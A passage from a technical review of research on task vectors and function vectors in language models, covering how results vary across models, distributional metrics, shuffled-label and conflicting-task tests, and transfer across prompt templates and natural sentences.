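Fixing the settings in advance avoids inflated results but can make a working task vector appear to fail, for example if the layer is badly chosen. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, which suggests that one rule might suit every model. But in Da Silva and colleagues' larger sample, the best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average over layers. Choosing the layer on held-out queries, as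 Hendel and colleagues did, avoids both errors but requires some extra data.

### How much results vary between models

Da Silva and colleagues tested the vectors on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They counted how many model-task pairs reached a given fraction of the model's 5-shot accuracy.

| Fraction of 5-shot accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after search | Task vector |
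|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| at least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| at least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| at least 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The default settings use strength 1 and the better of two numbers of heads, close to Todd and colleagues' original choices. With these, a function vector came within 10% of in-context accuracy in only a fifth of cases. The search raised this to about half. Some of that gain must come from picking the best of many noisy results, but its size suggests that the settings caused many of the original failures. Even after a search that favoured the method, function vectors failed to reach half of the 5-shot accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

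The vector's effect depended partly on how many heads were used to build it. On country to capital, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a vector built from just two heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had no real effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few specialised heads carry the task. Post-trained models also tended to gain more from additional heads than base models did.

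Tasks that translate from English into another language were the weakest group in many models and needed more heads than the other tasks. Four of the 11 tasks are of this kind, so the overall percentages might be higher with a different mix. Hendel and colleagues' results for the smallest Pythia model show the same weakness with a different extraction method, although their LLaMA models did well on these translations.

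Nobody has explained the differences between models. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, context length and other architectural features, and found no clear pattern. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models with 13 billion parameters or more. Function vectors showed no such pattern, and they did especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

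The accuracy of Nadaf's mean-difference vectors varies about as much, even though the prompts name the task. On hypernyms, where the model must name a word's category, the best accuracy was 8.5% in the base Llama 3.1 8B and 90.2% in the base Gemma 2 9B. Capitalising a word worked in 41% to 87% of cases in the Llama and Gemma models, but in at most 9% in the Mistral models. The past tense, one of the weakest tasks for function vectors in GPT-J, reached at least 82% in all six of Nadaf's models. Accuracy on a task in one model is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy on the same task in another.

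### Comparing the vector with in-context learning

Beating the zero-shot baseline is a weak test, because a vector can double a model's accuracy from 5% to 10% and still fall far short of its accuracy with demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which a task vector has formed only if inserting it gives performance close to that of in-context learning and better than zero-shot. The second condition excludes tasks that the model can do without help, such as returning the first item of a list. The result depends on what counts as "close", which has no fixed definition. In Da Silva and colleagues' results, 68% of searched function vectors pass if the threshold is three quarters of 5-shot accuracy, and 52% pass if it is nine tenths.

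Accuracy also ignores how confident the model is and which mistakes it makes. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a vector meant to stand in for demonstrations should give the same probabilities as the demonstrations do. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

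$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \sum_{c \in C} P_{\text{ICL}}(c \mid x) \log \frac{P_{\text{ICL}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{TV}}(c \mid x)} \right]$$

$P_{\text{ICL}}$ is the model's distribution with demonstrations, $P_{\text{TV}}$ is its distribution with the vector, and $C$ is the set of possible labels. The outer average is over queries, and a value of zero means the distributions match exactly. Suppose the model calls a review positive with probability 0.9 when given the demonstrations and 0.6 when given the vector. Both give the same answer, so their accuracy is the same, but the divergence is 0.23. The metric doesn't use correct answers, so if the demonstrations mislead the model, a vector scores well by misleading it in the same way.

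Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the labels, rescaled to sum to one, rather than those of the model's whole vocabulary. A vector can therefore get a perfect score even if it makes the model give "positive" and "negative" a combined probability of 1%, provided the ratio between them is right. This is reasonable for classification, which they mainly study. Mapping countries to capitals has no short list of labels, so the metric would have to cover either all capitals or the whole vocabulary.

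The metric was computed on four classification tasks in two models for four kinds of vector, including task vectors and function vectors, with 20 sets of demonstrations. Lower mismatch went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. Some correlation is inevitable because in-context learning was usually accurate on these tasks, so a vector that closely imitates it must be accurate as well. The correlation shows that the metric is a usable substitute for accuracy when correct answers are missing, but not that it measures anything beyond accuracy.

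Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to reduce the mismatch, which they call the linear task vector. They run 256 queries with and without demonstrations and record the last token's state at the final layer each time. With ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the change from the zero-shot state:

$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - WH \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

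The columns of $H$ are the zero-shot states, and the columns of $Y$ are the differences the demonstrations make. For a new query with zero-shot state $h$, the method adds $W^\star h$ to $h$. Making the states similar limits the mismatch in the probabilities, because the model computes its output directly from the final state. Kwon and colleagues prove that $d_{\text{NTP}}$ is at most a constant times the root mean squared distance between the states.

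They tested all the methods on eight classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a film review. The table gives average accuracies.

| Model | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | Linear task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 61.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
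| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 68.9% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

In Kwon and colleagues' tests, function vectors barely beat the zero-shot baseline, whereas they did much better in Todd and colleagues' tests. Several differences in method could contribute. Kwon and colleagues built every function vector from ten heads, while Todd and colleagues used 50 for Llama 2 13B. Kwon and colleagues also let the model choose only among the labels, so a vector couldn't raise the score by making the model answer in the right format. Their inputs were sentences rather than single words, and their prompts already indicated the task with words such as "Sentiment". Still, the result agrees with the failure of the sentiment vector in GPT-J and suggests that the high scores on word pairs don't carry over to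 classifying text.

Kwon and colleagues also replaced the matrix with one constant vector, the average difference that demonstrations make at the final layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this gave 55.7%, below the zero-shot baseline, while the matrix gave 75.2%. They conclude that the added vector must depend on the query. That follows for the final layer, because no later layer can combine the vector with the query, so a constant changes each label's score by the same amount for every query. A function vector is added much earlier, and the remaining layers can respond to it differently for each query, so this comparison doesn't rule out using a constant vector at an earlier layer.

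The linear method also changes what is tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the experimenter fits a matrix of almost 17 million entries to the effects of in-context learning, so the matrix could perform part of the classification itself. Its high accuracy shows that a linear map can reproduce much of the effect of demonstrations on the final state, which is useful for reducing the computation that long prompts require. But it is weak evidence that the model itself represents the task as a single vector.

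### What a successful insertion implies

When a constant vector from one set of prompts makes a model name countries' capitals in new prompts, the vector is sufficient to trigger that ability in that model. Because the vector is the same for France and Japan, the difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo" has to come from the query and the model's own weights. This fits Todd and colleagues' view of function vectors as triggers, and Nadaf likewise concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

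A successful insertion doesn't show that the vector contains the mapping from countries to capitals. The vector might identify the relation, or it might only favour a kind of answer, such as city names, and leave the model to find the city that best fits the query. Accuracy on zero-shot prompts can't distinguish these possibilities when both lead to the same answer, such as "Paris".

Inducing a task by inserting a vector does not show that in-context learning normally works through such a vector. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression, where each prompt gives examples of an unknown linear function and the model must predict its value at a new point. In a three-layer model, inserting a task vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing, and in-context learning did somewhat better than the vector. In deeper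 models the task vectors became less distinct, possibly because those models can solve the regression directly from the examples without storing a summary of the task.

Yang and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for forming a usable task vector at a chosen place. Inserted vectors then worked about as well as demonstrations, while in-context learning stayed about as accurate as before. Two models can therefore be equally good at learning from examples but differ greatly in how much of the task a single vector captures. The experiments used tiny models, an artificial task and a special prompt format, so the result may not hold for large language models.

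A failed insertion is hard to interpret. The failure on synonyms in GPT-J could mean that the model spreads that task over many heads or positions, or that the extraction missed a vector that exists. Trying more settings or a better extraction method can turn a failure into a success, as Da Silva and colleagues' search often did, but no number of failed attempts rules out a vector that works. Ablation tests whether ordinary in-context learning depends on a component, and the best evidence from it, by Yin and Steinhardt, concerns the attention heads rather than the vector that researchers build from them.

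## Restoring a task when the examples are wrong or conflicting

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations to conflict with an inserted vector. To test vectors in less favourable prompts, Todd and colleagues added function vectors to shuffled-label prompts, and Hendel and colleagues inserted the task vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. The vectors scored well in both tests, but the first test is easier than the zero-shot test, and the second removes much of the conflict it sets up.

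### What shuffling removes and what it keeps

In Todd and colleagues' template, an antonym prompt with three demonstrations, instead of their ten, looks like this before and after shuffling:

| Prompt | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Q: tall A: short | Q: wet A: dry | Q: hot A: cold | Q: early A: |
| Shuffled | Q: tall A: cold | Q: wet A: short | Q: hot A: dry | Q: early A: |

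The experimenter adds the function vector at the last colon of the shuffled prompt, at the same layer as in the zero-shot test, and checks whether the model answers "late".

The shuffled prompts that Todd and colleagues call uninformative still contain a lot of information. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) distinguish four things a model can pick up from demonstrations: the pairing of inputs with outputs, the kind of text used as input, the possible outputs, and the format. Shuffling removes only this pairing. A shuffled antonym prompt still shows that the inputs are common adjectives and that the answer is another adjective.

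Min and colleagues found that pairing inputs with their correct labels mattered little. On 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, replacing the labels of 16 demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all their models. Using unrelated text as inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

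Later work showed that correct labels often matter more than Min and colleagues found. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Where in-context learning beat guessing, random labels almost always made the correct label less probable. In Llama 2 70B this happened on all nine tasks, and on film reviews the geometric mean of that probability fell by about 40%. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they didn't look at probabilities, used only 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and may have included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) also found that correct labels mattered much more in some settings than in Min and colleagues'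 averages, and *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) found that wrong demonstrations significantly hurt text generation.

The pairing matters for Todd and colleagues' tasks. On queries that GPT-J gets right with correct demonstrations, shuffling the labels cuts its accuracy to 39.1%. This drop is much larger than Min and colleagues', probably in part because the tasks have many possible outputs. A random label is right half the time when there are two equally common labels, but shuffling ten demonstrations with ten different outputs leaves only one pair correct on average.

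Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found that the pairing also matters more for some tasks of this kind than for others. In Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the information that passes from the demonstrations' outputs to the end of the prompt with information from mismatched pairs, such as "France" with "London". The model then failed on four of five tasks, including capitals and the past tense, but kept over 90% of its accuracy at naming an athlete's sport. For that task, people's names next to sports were evidently enough, even when the pairs were wrong. Shuffling the pairs in such a task therefore removes almost nothing that a vector could restore.

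### Comparison with the zero-shot test

The table shows Todd and colleagues' average accuracies on their six main tasks, before and after adding either a function vector or the plain average of the hidden state (the "layer average"). Accuracy with correct demonstrations is 100%, and the "gap closed" is the share of the difference between the starting accuracy and 100% that adding the vector recovers.

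| Model and vector | Shuffled labels | Gap closed | Zero-shot | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, function vector | 39.1% → 90.8% | 85% | 5.5% → 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-J, layer average | 39.1% → 79.5% | 66% | 5.5% → 9.5% | 4% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 32.5% → 90.7% | 86% | 6.7% → 57.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 52.3% → 96.5% | 93% | 8.2% → 83.8% | 82% |

In GPT-J, the function vector adds about 52 points in both settings, but the layer average adds about 40 points in shuffled-label prompts and only 4 in zero-shot prompts. The zero-shot test is therefore harder to pass with a crude vector like the layer average. Layer 9 may suit the layer average poorly, but Todd and colleagues used that layer in both settings, so it can't easily explain the difference.

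The most likely explanation is that the model can already infer from the shuffled prompt what kind of answer to give. Bakalova and colleagues studied the mistakes Gemma made when they interfered with the information from the demonstrations. When they kept the set of possible outputs and broke only the pairing between inputs and outputs, Gemma often gave a wrong answer from the right set, such as another country's capital. When they replaced all the demonstrations' words with random ones, it often copied the query or another word from the prompt. A vector added to a shuffled-label prompt therefore mostly has to influence the choice between answers of the right kind, while in a zero-shot prompt it also has to convey what kind of answer to give.

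The layer average may have a further advantage in shuffled-label prompts. It comes from 10-shot prompts and probably resembles the hidden state that a shuffled 10-shot prompt produces, so adding it would disturb the model less than in a zero-shot prompt.

Shuffled prompts are harder in one respect because wrong demonstrations can mislead the model. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) identified attention heads, mostly in later layers, that attend to false labels in similar demonstrations and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect prompts. Todd and colleagues add the vector a third of the way up the model, so any such heads can still act after the insertion. The vector's high accuracy despite this counts in its favour. But randomly shuffled pairs follow no rule, so the vector doesn't have to overcome a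 consistent alternative.

### Demonstrations of one task, a vector for another

In Hendel and colleagues' test, all the demonstrations in the prompt correctly show task A, but the experimenter replaces the final arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with the task vector for task B, which accepts the same inputs. For example, the demonstrations might put verbs into the past tense, while the vector comes from prompts that turn verbs into "-ing" forms. If the query is "walk", the answer "walked" follows the demonstrations and "walking" follows the vector.

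| Demonstrations (task A) | Vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no vector | Accuracy on B, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. The verb tasks support this best. The list tasks are less convincing because a model may return the first item anyway, as LLaMA 30B did 96% of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector. Erasing the information about task A might be enough to restore that default. Inserting the arrow's state from an ordinary zero-shot run would be a suitable control. It would also help to know how many of the wrong answers were right for task A, since only those would show that the model followed the demonstrations instead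 of the vector.

A more basic limitation is that replacement erases everything the first $L$ layers gathered at the arrow about task A, so the vector is not tested against that information. Only the later layers can bring it back, by attending to the demonstrations again. The high scores suggest that they mostly don't, which supports Hendel and colleagues' view that the model has largely finished inferring the task by layer $L$. But the scores are weak evidence that the vector for task B would outweigh the information about task A if the hidden state contained both. Addition keeps both, so the model gives the answer for task B only if the vector outweighs what is already there.

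Todd and colleagues do add their vector, but their shuffled demonstrations don't demonstrate a competing task. Adding a vector to a prompt with good demonstrations of another task would test dominance more strongly than either experiment. The experimenter would have to keep the vector at roughly the strength the model itself produces, because a large enough vector can override almost anything.

### Selecting and scoring with the same corruption

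Todd and colleagues use shuffled-label prompts both to select heads by their causal indirect effect (CIE) and to score the resulting vector. Using the same kind of prompt for both steps could inflate the score.

First, the tasks used to test the vector overlap with those used to select the heads. All six main tasks are abstractive, and Todd and colleagues selected the heads on abstractive tasks. This probably inflates the results only slightly, because the selection picks just 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads for 18 tasks at once. The 34 additional tasks provide a partial check, since many are extractive and weren't used in the selection. With the vector, accuracy on these 34 tasks in shuffled-label prompts averaged 80.4% in GPT-J and 93.0% in Llama 2 70B. But these averages also include abstractive tasks and have no baselines, so they don't show how much the vector improved accuracy. Selecting heads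 on some tasks and testing the vector on others, as Yin and Steinhardt did for ablation, would remove the overlap.

Second, Todd and colleagues select heads by how well they restore the pairing that shuffling breaks, then test how well the sum of those heads restores the same pairing. Holding out tasks wouldn't fix this overlap, but testing in zero-shot prompts does. There, GPT-J's function vector beats the layer average by 48 points, compared with 11 in shuffled-label prompts. The 100% ceiling limits the 11-point gap, but the 48-point gap shows that selecting heads helps a lot even in a type of prompt that wasn't used for the selection.

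Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, found some further evidence that the selection score is useful beyond shuffled prompts. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, function vectors worked better on tasks where the top 20 heads had a higher total CIE. But they compared only a few tasks, ranging from capitals to rewriting toxic sentences, so the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between one-word tasks and changes of style.

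Using a different corruption for the selection would also address the problem. One could take the inputs from elsewhere, as in "Peru → short, seven → dry", which keeps the possible outputs but removes the usual kind of input. One could also replace the outputs with unrelated words. Shuffling the inputs instead of the outputs wouldn't be different enough, because it produces the same kind of mismatched pairs in another order.

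Two studies have tried corruptions like these, though neither repeated Todd and colleagues' test with them. Bakalova and colleagues replaced every input and output, including the query, with random words to find which connections in Gemma are necessary for a task. They then selected ten heads per task with Todd and colleagues' method, and most of these heads belonged to the circuit they had found. This suggests that at least some of the heads selected by shuffling also matter under other corruptions, although the overlap is weaker evidence if the circuit is large.

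*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* selected heads by comparing their outputs with the directions that the model uses to produce the label words, which required no corruption. Some of these heads help the model recognise the possible labels, and vectors built from them raised zero-shot classification accuracy to about the level of in-context learning. The study then scrambled the letters of the input texts. Removing the recognition heads still did great damage, but removing the heads that pick the right label made little difference. When the study instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads mattered much less. This is further evidence that the type of corruption affects which heads seem important.

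Researchers still use shuffled labels to select heads. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does so for a part-of-speech task, where "tree: noun, run: verb" might become "tree: adverb, run: noun". It patches in each head's output from the correctly labeled prompt with the same query, rather than an average over many queries. A head can therefore score well by carrying the answer instead of information about the task.

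### Vectors from wrong demonstrations

All these insertion tests use vectors from correct demonstrations, so they don't show whether wrong demonstrations can still yield a good vector. Todd and colleagues' results provide little evidence on this, because they average only over prompts that the model answers correctly. A direct test would be to extract vectors from prompts with increasing numbers of wrong pairs and insert each into the same zero-shot prompts.

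The closest published experiment appears to be by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, who varied the share of wrong pairs but measured how well the hidden states of different tasks separate, not what happens when one inserts them. They recorded the last token's state on simple letter and list tasks, by default with 15 demonstrations. For two tasks $t$ and $u$, their measure is

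$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_u}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_u \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean state for task $t$ and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of the task's states from that mean. Lower values mean better separation. Jiang and colleagues sum this over all pairs of tasks.

When fewer than 40% of the pairs were wrong, the measure stayed below 1 at the best layer and in-context learning accuracy barely changed. Above 40%, the states of different tasks increasingly overlapped and accuracy fell quickly. Separation usually improves up to the middle layers and then declines, but this pattern disappeared when all the pairs were wrong. A wrong pair near the end of the prompt did more harm than one near the beginning, because later correct pairs partly made up for early mistakes.

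These results suggest that a vector from a prompt with a few wrong pairs would still work. With correct demonstrations, inserted task vectors worked best at the layer where the tasks' states were best separated. But states can be easy to tell apart and still fail to trigger their tasks, so testing this would require inserting the vector. Jiang and colleagues also found, again with correct demonstrations, that the mean of many task vectors worked better than individual ones. Averaging might therefore cancel out random labelling mistakes, though not mistakes that follow a pattern.

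## Transfer to new templates and to ordinary sentences

In the zero-shot and shuffled-label tests, the recipient prompt has the same template as the prompts that supplied the vector. For example, Todd and colleagues extract a function vector at the colon of "A:" and insert it at the colon of another "A:". A vector could do well in both tests and still depend on this template. Experimenters can check this by changing the recipient prompt's template or replacing it with an ordinary sentence.

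### Twenty new templates

Todd and colleagues inserted the vectors from their question-and-answer template into GPT-J, again at layer 9, in prompts with 20 other templates. The templates differ in the labels and separators around the inputs and outputs. Some use labels close to the originals, such as "question:" and "answer:", while others use "x:" and "f(x):" or only an arrow. One puts "A:" before the input and "B:" before the output, so the label that marked the answer in the source prompts marks the query here. None of the templates names the task.

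| Recipient prompts | Without vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, original template | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Shuffled labels, 20 new templates | 32.3% ± 12.8 | 76.2% ± 13.8 |
| Zero-shot, original template | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Zero-shot, 20 new templates | 6.2% ± 4.3 | 40.0% ± 16.7 |

The figures are averages over the six main tasks, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The vectors clearly still work in the new templates, but zero-shot accuracy is 17.5 points lower than with the original template, a drop of almost a third. Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar, which is generous for zero-shot prompts.

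The zero-shot results also vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, about one in six is below 23%. The standard deviation doesn't show whether a few templates work badly for every task or a few tasks work badly in most templates. Accuracy differs greatly between tasks even with the original template, so the new templates may account for only part of the variation.

The average may be lower because the vector contains something specific to "Q:" and "A:", or because the new templates are harder for GPT-J regardless of the vector. GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled-label prompts without a vector is also lower (32.3% against 39.1%), which gives the second explanation some support. Separating the two would require extracting vectors from the new templates as well and testing every combination of source and recipient template.

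### Query words in sentences

To test function vectors in natural text, Todd and colleagues put a query word into a sentence such as 'The word "limitless", means' and let GPT-J continue it. They add the function vector at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token. They then use a text search to check whether the expected answer appears in the first five new tokens, or the first ten for capitals. In this example, GPT-J writes "without limits" on its own and "finite" with the antonym vector.

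The table gives accuracy with the vector for five tasks and five sentences. The last row gives results for the same test on ordinary zero-shot prompts, which come from a separate set of runs.

| Prompt | Antonym | English to French | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 51.2% | 94.3% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 41.7% | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
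| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 19.0% | 76.1% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| A longer sentence about meeting "x" in a book and looking it up in a dictionary, ending in "it means" | 46.0% | 45.6% | 97.8% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 44.2% | 81.5% | 57.2% | 77.0% |
| Zero-shot "Q: x A:" | 48.2% | 44.7% | 70.5% | 19.7% | 47.0% |

Without the vector, accuracy was at most 2.7% on every task except capitalising, where it ranged from 3.7% to 12.5%. The vector therefore had a large effect in almost every cell. This is also some evidence that the effect does not depend on the template, because these prompts end in words such as "means" and "for" instead of a colon. The dictionary sentence contains several other words that have opposites or translations, yet the model usually transformed the quoted one.

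Todd and colleagues conclude that the vectors for all six tasks, including antonyms, work about as well in sentences as in zero-shot prompts. The past-tense vector averages 49% over the five sentences, more than twice its zero-shot score. But the higher scores in sentences may reflect a less strict test. In a zero-shot prompt, the experimenter inserts the vector once and checks only the next token, so an answer that begins with a quotation mark counts as wrong. In a sentence, the experimenter inserts the vector at every step, and the model has five tokens in which to produce the answer.

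The vectors do worst with "When I think of x, I usually" on every task in the table except antonyms, where they do worst with the dictionary sentence. The natural next words are "think of", so the answer comes later and fewer tokens are left for it. The vector may also act on the wrong word. With an English-to-Spanish vector, GPT-J continued this sentence for "shoes" with "pense sobre zapatos", translating the verb as well as the query. Something similar could explain the past-tense result of 16.1%, since the word after "usually" is a verb.

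For country to capital, Todd and colleagues used three different sentences:

| Prompt | Without vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited x, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of x, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

The second sentence has a high baseline because it already calls for a place, and a capital is a natural recommendation for a traveller. This leaves less for the vector to add. For Italy, GPT-J produced Florence without the vector and Rome with it. The third sentence is better evidence because it could continue in many ways, and it gains 65 points, compared with 47 for the second. For the Netherlands, GPT-J produced tulips, windmills and cheese without the vector and Amsterdam with it. The first sentence scores lowest with the vector, though it still gains 53 points.

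The capitals vector averaged 67% accuracy over the three sentences, well below its 83% in zero-shot prompts, even though the model had ten tokens to name the city. Transfer to sentences was worse for capitals than for most of the other tasks.

### An antonym where the sentence calls for a synonym

The sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" conflicts with the antonym vector. GPT-J normally follows the wording, but for "injure", adding the vector changed its completion from "harm" to "heal", which makes the sentence false. The vector raised the rate of expected antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, although the result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 11 points). The 52.7% rate is within the range for the other four sentences, so the conflicting wording did little to weaken the vector's effect.

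This is better evidence that a vector can outweigh its context than either test with wrong or conflicting demonstrations. Randomly shuffled pairs contain no competing task, and Hendel and colleagues overwrote much of the model's information about the competing task. Here the experimenter adds the vector at its natural strength, without overwriting whatever information about synonyms the hidden state holds. But a short phrase may be much easier to outweigh than ten consistent demonstrations, and inserting the vector at every generated token gives it repeated influence. It would also help to know how many of the other answers were synonyms.

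The result also shows a risk of using such vectors. A vector can make the model perform a task even where it doesn't fit the context, such as giving an antonym where only a synonym makes sense.

### What the text search misses

When scoring only searches for one word, any continuation that contains it gets full credit, however bad the rest is. Todd and colleagues print some sample continuations that show several effects this score does not measure.

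Some of the continuations switch to another language. After translating "link" as "lien", GPT-J continued the sentence in French and repeated the same statement about synonyms. With the Spanish vector, one continuation mixed English and Spanish within a clause, beginning "I leído un libro". Todd and colleagues suggest that the vector has captured more than the one-word task it came from. This may be right, but the experimenter keeps adding the vector after the answer, which would keep making French more likely either way. Adding it only at the last token of the prompt would show how much of the change persists without further additions.

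Other samples are repetitive or false. For Saint Lucia, the model named the capital, Castries, and then repeated "It is a very beautiful city". For Italy, it added that Rome is the largest city in the world. GPT-J is a fairly weak model that also makes mistakes without a vector, so we can't tell from a few selected samples whether the vector made the text worse. We would need to compare many continuations with and without it.

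The test also includes no text on which the vector should have no effect. Every prompt contains a query word, and most of the sentences are about that word's meaning, so they are close to reworded questions. If the antonym vector also reversed adjectives in a news report or a recipe, this test wouldn't detect it.

### A comparison in a chat model

Brumley and colleagues repeated the natural-text test in Llama 2-Chat 7B on antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalising, using sentences from Todd and colleagues' set. They compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which are computed from differences between hidden states for pairs of wanted and unwanted examples and added at every layer and every token. For each task, they tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and the number of examples, but they kept the function vectors' settings fixed.

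Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four tasks, whether in zero-shot prompts, shuffled prompts with three demonstrations or natural text. Both kinds of vector were generally less accurate in natural text than in the question-and-answer prompts. Function vectors still beat the baseline considerably on every task, while in-context vectors improved on it little or not at all for some tasks.

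The loss of accuracy in sentences differs from Todd and colleagues' result. It is more surprising because sentences were scored more leniently. The answer could come anywhere in the output, while in zero-shot prompts the first generated word had to match. One reason for the difference may be that the chat model started from a higher accuracy. Its function vector for capitalising reached 97.1% in zero-shot prompts, compared with 70.5% in GPT-J.

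Chat training is another possible reason, but the evidence conflicts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models resistant to steering meant to introduce a concept into their text. But Nadaf found that on short answers, instruction tuning raised steering accuracy by 7 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model family. Testing the base and chat versions of one model on the same sentences would help settle this.

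Brumley and colleagues also measured how repetitive the output was, using the variety of its two- and three-word sequences. Function vectors at their normal strength on zero-shot prompts had little effect on this measure. Other strengths made the output incoherent, and adding the vector at more than two layers also damaged fluency. Studies that search over strengths and score only a short answer could miss such damage, because a setting that gives the right first word could still make the rest of the sentence incoherent.

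The two methods differed more when the task required whole sentences, in this case continuing a negative review with positive text. The function vector lowered the share of positive outputs from 24% to 15%. In-context vectors raised it to 87%, but the output became much more repetitive, and Brumley and colleagues had to leave the most repetitive texts ungraded. Neither method gave a satisfactory result, although in-context vectors would seem to have done so if judged by success rate alone.

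### Every pair of eight templates

Nadaf tested transfer between templates on a much larger scale, using mean-difference vectors for 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Each task has eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates include a formal one, "Antonym relation: x maps to", a symbolic one, "antonym(x) =", and one in natural wording, "The opposite of x is". Templates in the remaining style are direct questions.

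Nadaf extracts a vector from five-demonstration prompts in each of eight templates and inserts it into zero-shot prompts in the same template and in the other seven. This gives 56 directed pairs of different templates per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. Nadaf tests each pair on 50 prompts. The table gives results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and omits three tasks on which the vector's accuracy was below 10% even in its own template.

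| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Object to colour | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
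| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

Most of the gaps between the last two columns are small. Averaged over tasks, the loss from changing the template is 2 to 6 percentage points in all six models. Vectors transferred about as well between styles as within one, with no significant difference in any model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the style of the source prompts.

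For some tasks, raw accuracy can understate how much of a vector's benefit is lost in a new template, because the model already does much of the task without the vector. For English to Spanish, a vector from the same template adds about 27 points over the baseline, but one from another template adds only about 10, so nearly two thirds of the benefit is lost. For capitals, about 94% remains.

Todd and colleagues' 20-template test left open how much it helps to match the source template to the recipient. In this design's 56 pairs, every template is the source seven times and the recipient seven times, so a template that is generally a poor source or a difficult recipient lowers the same-template and cross-template averages about equally. The gap between the averages therefore mainly measures the advantage of matching, which is small for most tasks.

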